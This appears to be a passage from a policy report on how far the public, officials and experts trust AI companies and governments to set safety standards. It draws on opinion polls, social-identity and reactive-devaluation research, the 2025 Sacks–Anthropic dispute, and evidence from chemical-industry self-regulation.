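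Trust in AI companies and trust in government often move together. In the Anthropic survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution on the list more. In the Pew surveys, distrust of both companies and government fell among Republicans between 2024 and 2026 and rose among Democrats. But nationally, distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent, while distrust of companies stayed at 59 percent.

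Other polls also show little trust in companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September 2026, found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 76 percent said that businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. The Gallup and earlier Quinnipiac questions cover any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital chain, so they are weaker evidence of opinion about frontier developers.

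Low trust in companies is a problem for rules that companies write. In a Verasight survey, 43 percent of people thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15 percent saw both motives equally, and a third said they didn't know enough to judge. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would therefore start with few people inclined to trust its founders' motives.

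In the Anthropic survey, 43 percent of respondents trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, more than twice the share who trusted any company or government body. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it has proposed mandatory independent testing, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of AI companies. The result gives some support for using external evaluators, though people may not consider an evaluator independent if the developer pays for the work.

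Many Americans haven't decided which institution they would trust most to run the most capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults for RAND in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor these systems, 78 percent gave a score of at least 6 out of 10. Respondents were then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?"

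The most common answer was "None of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Those who cared most about monitoring were more likely to favour the multinational partnership and less likely to favour private firms.

Sargent and colleagues treat "None of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also reflect a lack of confidence in every option. The question is also about running AI systems rather than regulating them. A person might want a private company to run a model and a government to inspect it.

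### What officials think

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022, and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and by 2023 a majority in both parties held this view. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

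The timing suggests that ChatGPT changed officials' minds, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other influences in the same year. Across both surveys, 72 percent of officials thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Only 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52 percent did not. Most thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

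These answers are now mainly of historical interest because the officials gave them before California passed SB 53 and before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Local officials also have little direct power over frontier developers, although their policies can spread. Seattle's AI guidelines, for example, influenced Washington state's law.

Hatz and colleagues did not survey state legislators, members of Congress or regulators' staff. Their results therefore can't show whether California's officials trust OpenAI, whether the EU's AI Office thinks Meta takes safety seriously, or whether regulators trust developers more than the public does. Legislators' votes are public, but a vote for an AI law may reflect party discipline, lobbying or a deal over another bill as much as the legislator's opinion of the companies.

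Government institutes publish some judgements, such as the American centre's evaluation of DeepSeek, but that evaluation covers how particular models performed in tests, not how well the company manages risk or whether it keeps its promises. An institute that relies on a developer's voluntary cooperation also has a reason to keep its criticism private, so if it publishes no complaints, that doesn't mean it approves of the developer.

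### Experts and the public

Experts and the public are hard to compare because few studies ask both groups the same questions in the same way. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The public worried about AI getting out of control and saw few benefits, while the influential figures saw many benefits and put more emphasis on regulation.

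The researchers suggest that the influential figures talk about regulation to distract from their interest in making money, but the study doesn't establish this. Only 31 of the 100 figures came from industry, and the rest included academics, officials and artists. The researchers also took the figures' views from magazine interviews, where questions about new laws would prompt more talk of regulation, while members of the public entered their hopes and fears on a website.

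Moreira and colleagues found that academics, younger people and non-billionaires had views closer to the public's. The gap with the public may therefore have more to do with wealth and position than with knowledge of AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg found a related difference between people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job, and people with none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. Few people in this group are likely to be AI experts, but most executives, legislators and senior officials belong to it. The people who write the rules may therefore be more willing than the average citizen to accept risk for the sake of innovation, and more confident that a government should be in charge.

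The frontier standards concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but members of the public may have other dangers in mind when they ask for safety. In the Anthropic survey, the most common fears were job loss (64 percent), becoming unable to think without AI (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). Respondents most wanted government action on privacy and child safety. A developer could meet every requirement of the EU Code's safety chapter without addressing most of these concerns.

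Loss of control worries most people when pollsters ask about it. In September 2026, 73 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Why support may not become pressure

Outside testing has overwhelming public support. According to Verasight, 89 percent of Americans want an independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that likely voters preferred mandatory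 standards to every alternative they were offered.

These polls show which way people lean, but not how much they care. Respondents to the Anthropic survey chose what they thought were the three best ways to make sure that AI benefits humanity. Of these respondents, 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent chose putting safety before growth, but only 29 percent chose independent watchdogs with real power and 27 percent chose slowing development for safety. Many people seem to approve of outside testing without making it a priority, so a legislator who ignores their view may not lose their votes.

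Opinions about the details are also unsettled. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A company that opposes a rule can try to win these people over or wait for attention to move on.

Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 67 percent disapproved of how Donald Trump was handling it. But few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A voter who wants stricter rules can vote against the president's party without expecting the other party to do better.

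Companies have even less to fear from distrustful customers. The share of American adults who used chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although Pew changed the question slightly. Distrust of AI companies did not fall in that time, so many people must be using products from an industry they don't trust. Heavy users still want regulation. In the Anthropic survey, 74 percent of the heaviest users wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 percent of everyone. A user who gave up a chatbot would lose something useful and barely affect the developer, while a law would bind every developer.

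Public opinion can still influence policy when an issue affects people locally. The Los Angeles Times reports that data centres became prominent in major races before the November elections. A data centre affects a particular town, whose residents know which officials approved it. An inadequate test of a frontier model is not tied to any one place, and people usually hear about it only after an accident, if at all.

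Broad public support for a safety rule is probably most useful to a legislator who already wants one. Companies can argue that the rule is expensive or badly drafted, but they will find it hard to persuade her that her voters oppose it.

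## How professional, party and national loyalties shape judgements

Most people will not read the EU Code or the White House Accord. They are more likely to hear that Anthropic supports a rule, that Donald Trump opposes it or that it would help China, and to judge the rule on that basis. Executives and officials do read these texts, but knowing who wrote them may also influence their judgement.

The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner argued in 1979 that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. This idea, social identity theory, grew out of experiments in which Tajfel tested how little it takes to make people favour their own group.

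### Groups that mean almost nothing

According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the first participants were 64 schoolboys from Bristol, aged 14 and 15, who already knew one another. Each boy guessed how many dots appeared on a screen. The experimenters told him in private that he was an overestimator or an underestimator, but they had sorted the boys at random. In another version, they sorted boys by a supposed preference for the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky. No boy knew who else was in his group.

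Next, each boy decided how much money two anonymous boys would get by choosing from a list of paired amounts. In one list, the options ranged from 19 points for a boy in his own group and 25 for a boy in the other group to 7 and 1. Choosing 7 and 1 gave the boy in his own group 12 fewer points but put him ahead of the other boy. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, explains that the boys consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the two recipients' combined total.

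Other researchers have reproduced the effect fairly reliably. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found it in all 20 countries they studied in 2025, though its strength varied. Most earlier studies used white, middle-class students from the Global North. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also report that people discriminate more when they believe they chose their group, share a fate with its members, or see the other group as immoral. Someone who has joined an AI company or a campaign against one meets the first two conditions, and often the third.

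People may favour their own group partly out of self-interest. In 1993 David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues told some participants that they would get a fixed payment whatever anyone else decided, and these participants showed little or no favouritism. The others may have favoured their group because they expected its members to do the same for them.

### The same proposal from a different author

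Reactive devaluation is the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an opponent made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger demonstrated this in the 1980s by asking American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts to American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When people thought the plan was Ronald Reagan's, 90 percent said it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent when they thought it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent when they thought it was Mikhail Gorbachev's.

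Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested reactions to real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews rated a plan written by their own government lower when they believed the Palestinians had written it. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. Political divisions among Israeli Jews mattered too, as hawks thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people, but doves did not.

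Maoz and colleagues also explored whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. That could easily happen with AI standards. Readers may take "independent evaluator" to mean a demanding auditor if a friend proposes it and a paid consultant if a rival does.

An opponent's reaction to a text can affect how people judge it, even if the opponent didn't write it. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had offered. Their opinion of the concession depended on whether the Palestinians were reported to have accepted or rejected it.

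These reactions can be reasonable, because an opponent's enthusiasm for a proposal may reflect something it knows and you don't. When OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a competitor has some reason to suspect that OpenAI's models do well on that measure.

Party labels can have an even larger effect. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave 79 American students a newspaper-style report about a welfare programme he had made up. The generous version of the programme gave a family with one child almost $800 a month and many extra benefits, while the stringent version gave $250 and very little else. The report said that either 95 percent of House Democrats or 95 percent of House Republicans supported the programme, and included matching quotations from politicians. The students, who all had strong party loyalties, then rated the programme from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely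 in favour).

| Students and programme | Democrats support it | Republicans support it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, stringent | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, stringent | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Liberal students supported a stringent welfare programme if Democrats did, and conservative students supported a generous one if Republicans did. The students did have preferences of their own, since liberals in a second study who weren't told the parties' positions rated the generous programme 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. Liberals who thought they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as the rest. In a third study, conservatives who were told the parties' positions reported reading just as carefully as those who weren't, and remembered about as many details.

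The students also denied that their party had influenced them, saying they had relied on the details of the programme and their own philosophy of government. But they expected other people, especially their ideological opponents, to follow the party line. If AI researchers and executives think the same way, each side will see its own position as a response to the evidence and the other side's as a product of loyalty or money.

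Cohen unexpectedly found that a party's support for a programme swayed students more when the programme went against the party's usual position. Students may trust people who seem to be arguing against their own interests, or they may like moderates. Either way, a developer that supports an expensive rule could be more persuasive than a campaigner who has always wanted one.

These were small studies of committed student partisans, and the effect was smaller when Cohen removed the politicians' quotations. News that Democrats opposed the generous programme then lowered liberals' ratings by 1.1 points, from 5.20 to 4.07. Later experiments also give less reason to think that a party label settles the matter:

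- Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found in two large experiments that party labels have less influence on people who get more information about the policy.
- Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found in 2023 that arguments still persuade partisans when their own party's leader takes the opposite view, although the leader's view often had the larger effect. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results.
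- In the experiment that *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* describes, about half of the initial effect remained after three days.
- Hertz (2021) repeated a study by Fowler and Howell and confirmed that partisans also change their minds in response to the other party's leaders.

AI rules probably leave more room for labels than welfare does, since the Verasight survey suggests that many people know little about the subject.

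### Three professional camps

People who work on AI policy often divide themselves into three camps. AI safety researchers focus on catastrophes that more capable systems could cause, including loss of human control. AI ethics researchers focus on harms existing systems cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Advocates of faster development, or accelerationists, think delay itself leads to deaths and slower growth. Many researchers belong to more than one camp or to none.

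In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which brought professional, party and national loyalties into conflict. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for their work on the harms of language models, replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, and wanted regulators to deal with what companies were doing now.

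Accelerationists suspected financial motives. The investor Marc Andreessen, who had money in AI start-ups himself, argued that June that supporters of AI regulation were a mixture of true believers and executives who stood to profit from keeping competitors out. Other critics pointed out that Musk had registered a new AI company the same month he signed a letter asking his competitors to stop.

Safety researchers also attribute their critics' views to motive. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell suggested that some colleagues dismissed the risk from AI because they saw any mention of it as an attack on their field.

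Some of these suspicions may be right, but we can't use them to judge whether a six-month pause would have made anyone safer. Motives are relevant when someone asks to be believed without evidence, as a developer does when it describes an unreleased model that nobody else can test. The letter's signatories had no such private information, so readers could judge their argument without knowing their motives.

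People within each camp also disagreed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

Real disagreements underlie the accusations. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One cluster saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and the other saw it as an agent that humans may be unable to control. The table gives the average agreement of three professional groups with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

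| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups disagreed most about how dangerous AI is and least about the value of safety work. On average, people in industry disagreed more strongly than safety researchers with the idea that safety work wastes time. If that holds more widely, a dispute about outside testing may be more about how likely a disaster is than about whether safety matters.

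The survey is weak evidence about the whole field. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and the survey had no separate category for ethics researchers. It also cannot show that belonging to a camp changes what people believe, because people who fear a catastrophe are more likely to become safety researchers.

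Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about concepts from safety research. A safety researcher could conclude that the sceptics need to read more, though a sceptic could answer that people have little reason to study an idea they find implausible.

Researchers also differ over how to examine an AI system. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) criticises benchmarks that treat a model as an isolated predictor, and argues that evaluators should study how models, people and institutions affect one another. Someone who takes that view will think that a standard consisting of capability tests before release leaves out much of what matters, regardless of who wrote it.

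### David Sacks and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2025 added party loyalty to the professional quarrel. Jack Clark of Anthropic had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025). He described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

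On 14 October David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

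Others soon took sides. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" that had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. None of these remarks addressed what a state law should require.

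On 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied to the charge that Anthropic was harming start-ups. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and that it sells to tens of thousands of start-ups, so it would lose by harming them. The exemption frees small companies from the law's duties, but Anthropic could still gain from a law whose requirements it already largely met.

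Much of Amodei's statement was about which political side Anthropic was on. He agreed with Vice President JD Vance about the purpose of AI, praised Trump's AI plan, and named two Republican senators who shared his view on selling chips to China. He noted that Anthropic's advisory council includes former Trump officials. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most other major developers' models. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks had accused the company of producing "woke AI".

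Sacks and Krishnan had presented Anthropic as a member of the opposing group, so a purely technical defence of SB 53 would not have answered them. Amodei said that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics", but he also tried to show that Anthropic did not belong to that group. In December he met administration officials and senators from both parties to repair relations. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that one point of agreement was the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race.

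Loyalty and money are hard to separate here, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and Hoffman's firm has invested in Anthropic. Party loyalty alone can't explain Sacks's position, because in May 2026 he also opposed the voluntary review of new models that Trump's White House had drafted. A general dislike of AI regulation fits both of his positions better.

Musk is even harder to place in a camp. He signed the pause letter in 2023, supported SB 1047 in 2024, took Sacks's side against Anthropic in 2025 and endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026.

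### Party differences among American voters

The American public is less divided over AI safety rules than the people arguing about them on X. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Gallup conducted the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for slowing down.

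Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that Republicans oppose AI regulation more than Democrats and independents do, though more Republicans want it than oppose it.

The gap between Republican and Democratic voters on AI rules may be small because the parties haven't given them a clear position. Trump has called off one executive order on AI and signed another, and Republican senators helped reject the moratorium on state AI laws. If one party's leaders united behind strict rules and the other's against them, voters might follow, as they did on climate change.

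No published experiment appears to have tested how Americans judge the same AI safety rule when different parties endorse it. In the closest study, Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, a rule's purpose mattered more to respondents than who wrote it, unlike in Cohen's studies. But most respondents do not belong to a government or a technology firm, so the comparison is better evidence about trust than about loyalty to one's own group.

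### Whether the thought of China changes minds

Sacks and others argue that strict rules would give China the lead. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how such arguments affected 2,000 American adults, according to Zhang's interview with the Future of Life Institute. Their *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) discloses that the work was funded by the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation that also supports AI safety research.

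Everyone first read that experts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the other three read a short article:

- An official from the National Security Council urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The article gave the same warning about war, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

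People then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, possibly through common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that people weakly agreed with both statements. Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed their answers, by lowering support for military investment. The chapter gives the drop as 27 percent but doesn't specify the scale. The appeal to national advantage had no clear effect, perhaps because even the people who read no article had just learned of an arms race with China. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT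 appeared.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, which RAND funded from its own income and philanthropic gifts. In the survey, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at least 6.

Survey respondents who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more worried about China. RAND takes this to mean that fear of Chinese leadership comes from broader views of China rather than from anything specific to AI. That would fit an explanation based on national identity, but it would also fit fear of China's army, which is a matter of interests rather than identity. Respondents were not asked to choose between the two.

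These questions also did not ask people to give anything up. In Sargent and colleagues' survey for RAND that spring, responsible monitoring of the most capable systems was about as popular, so many people must want both.

In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, most chose stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. The firm's March 2025 survey had a similar result, with majorities in every party group. Swartz, who works at the firm, names no outside sponsor. The firm polls mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, and the published summary gives no percentages for this question, so outsiders can't tell how large the majority was.

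In a second poll from 2026, more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned the poll and had a clear interest in the result because it was campaigning for copyright protection from AI companies.

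Together the polls suggest that most Americans care about leading China but don't treat it as a reason to reject safety rules. The polls cannot show how voters would react to a specific law, because their wording is vague. "Stricter rules" could mean a published risk summary or a one-year pause, and losing the lead to China could mean anything from a slightly worse chatbot to a military defeat, which opponents of a real law would warn of.

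### Appealing to a larger group

If people favour their own group, one remedy is to make them part of a larger group that includes the other side. Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues tested this common in-group approach in an experiment published in 1989. Students first worked in groups of three on a wilderness survival problem, and then two groups met. In some meetings, the students sat among the other group's members and took a single name for all six. In others, the two groups sat apart and kept their own names, and in a third kind of meeting the six students acted as individuals.

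Students combined into one group and students treated as individuals both showed less bias than those who stayed in two groups. The combined students came to like the former outsiders more, while the individuals came to like their own former partners less. The first result is better for people who want developers to cooperate.

The employees of competing developers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acted somewhat like members of one profession. By appealing to American leadership, Amodei also gave the White House a national loyalty it could share with Anthropic. But that loyalty excludes Chinese developers. Presenting an American safety standard as a way to beat China may win over Republicans while making it harder for Chinese developers to accept the same text.

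The article quoting Hawking appealed to humanity, the widest possible group, and had no clear effect on Zhang and Dafoe's respondents. One short article is a weak test, but the result does not support the hope that reminding people of their common humanity will overcome national rivalry.

The students Gaertner and Dovidio studied had been in their first groups for less than an hour and had nothing important to lose by joining a larger one. Two developers who joined a larger group under a new name would still compete for the same customers. People can also assume that the larger group should share their own subgroup's values. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher might both join a movement for "responsible AI" and each feel that the other had misunderstood its purpose.

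### Telling loyalty from interest

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether developers' staff or regulators rate the same text differently when only the named author changes. The existing experiments used schoolboys, students, pedestrians and survey panels.

Suppose researchers asked OpenAI's staff to rate a rule requiring 20 business days of outside testing for every frontier model. They would tell half the staff that OpenAI had written the rule and the other half that Anthropic had. If the first group rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average and the second group 4.0, the stated author would clearly matter, but loyalty might not be the reason. Staff could suspect that Anthropic had chosen 20 days because its own models take less time to test.

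The researchers could check this by giving two more groups a credible account of what the rule would cost each company. The figures below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

| What the staff know | OpenAI wrote it | Anthropic wrote it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule and its author | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Also the costs, if suspicion about costs caused the gap | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
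| Also the costs, if loyalty caused the gap | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Comparing two companies would also keep legitimacy roughly constant, since neither has more right than the other to make rules for the industry. A similar test for regulators could attribute the same testing method to either the EU's AI Office or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Such a study would be difficult to run. Many participants would recognise a real text and know who wrote it, and an invented one might not seem important. Developers would have to let researchers question their staff, and employees might give the answer they thought their employer wanted. Few regulators work on frontier models, so a small difference between two groups of them could easily be due to chance.

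The result is hard to predict from studies of the public. Experts know much more about the policy, which should weaken the influence of the policy's author if Tappin and McKay's finding applies to them. But Cohen's better-informed students followed their party as closely as the less-informed ones, and somebody who has spent ten years in a profession is probably more attached to it than most voters are to a party.

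Companies' past choices can't replace the experiment, because a standard's author and its cost to the company usually change together. For example, Cohere's objection to a standards body run by American companies could come from national feeling or from commercial interest.

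## What happened when other industries wrote their own safety standards

Chemical companies, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers have operated under rules their own industries wrote, some for more than forty years. Companies in many industries have also adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects. Researchers have measured how well some of these arrangements worked, with results ranging from a large drop in accidents to a rise in pollution.

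### Responsible Care without inspectors

In 1984, poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to repair its reputation.

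The chemical industry's main American trade group, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in 1989. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply with a trivial cut, such as using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and a member of the group's board described its approach as gentle persuasion without coercion.

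King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using a federal inventory in which factories report their toxic emissions. Their data cover 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They measured each firm's performance in four steps:

1. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
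2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year.
3. They subtracted this from what the facility actually emitted. A positive score meant that it was dirtier than its peers.
4. They averaged the scores of each firm's facilities, giving larger ones more weight.

Members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, which makes sense because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than their peers. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler regressions. In stricter regressions that controlled for lasting differences between firms or facilities, the gap was not statistically significant. Neither type of regression showed any sign that membership helped.

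The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but that trend alone does not show that Responsible Care caused the decline. The main weakness in comparing members with other firms is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Poor performers had a good reason to join, because nobody checked whether they complied. Suppose the better reputation that comes with membership is worth 5 to a company, fees and paperwork cost 1, and the improvements the codes require cost a clean company 2 and a dirty one 8. If the association inspects its members and expels those that don't comply, the clean company gains 2 by joining and the dirty one would lose 4, so only the clean one joins. Without inspections, the dirty company can join, skip the improvements and gain 4.

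Economists call this adverse selection, and they call the skipped improvements moral hazard. Membership also gave companies a defense after an accident, since they could cite the codes as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. The trade group said it would expel persistent offenders but never did, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Because firms chose whether to join the self-regulation programme, they used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which could push a firm to join but shouldn't by itself prevent accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent.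 When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

The larger figure is too high if pressure over pollution also made managers more careful about explosions, but even the smaller one suggests that Responsible Care made plants safer. In a separate study of the same years, however, the two researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution code because an explosion destroys their own equipment and makes the news.

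The programme also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others more after a major crisis than before it, and that this effect shrank once the industry set up Responsible Care. Members therefore got much of what they wanted, even though their emissions fell no faster than those of other firms.

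### What outside audits changed

In 2002 the trade group announced that it would require every member to be certified by independent auditors. It launched the system in 2005 and gave all members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its facilities, and companies must renew their certificates every three years.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that emissions fell at both members' plants and other chemical plants once certification began, but certification did not make them fall noticeably faster at members' plants. The published version (2019), which used data on 821 plants, reached the same conclusion. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found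 that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either.

One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were low. Also, by 2002 government rules already covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so even perfect enforcement of the codes might have changed little.

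Andrew King is more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he writes that the industry responded constructively to his study with Lenox by adding audits and a system for disciplining members. He says later research suggests these changes helped, because members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. But he published that research in 2005, the year certification began, so it can hardly measure the audits' effect.

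The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, now publishes its members' results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that auditors check nearly 1,200 facilities and that sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 percent since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 percent, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14 percent. These figures can't show whether Responsible Care caused any of the changes, because they include no comparison with non-members.

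### ISO 14001 and the problem of who joins

Better evidence for audits comes from ISO 14001, which the standards body ISO launched in 1996. The standard sets no limit on pollution, but to earn a certificate, a facility must review its environmental practices, plan how to manage them, assign responsibility and prepare to correct problems. Setting up such a system and hiring an outside auditor costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and the auditors return every year.

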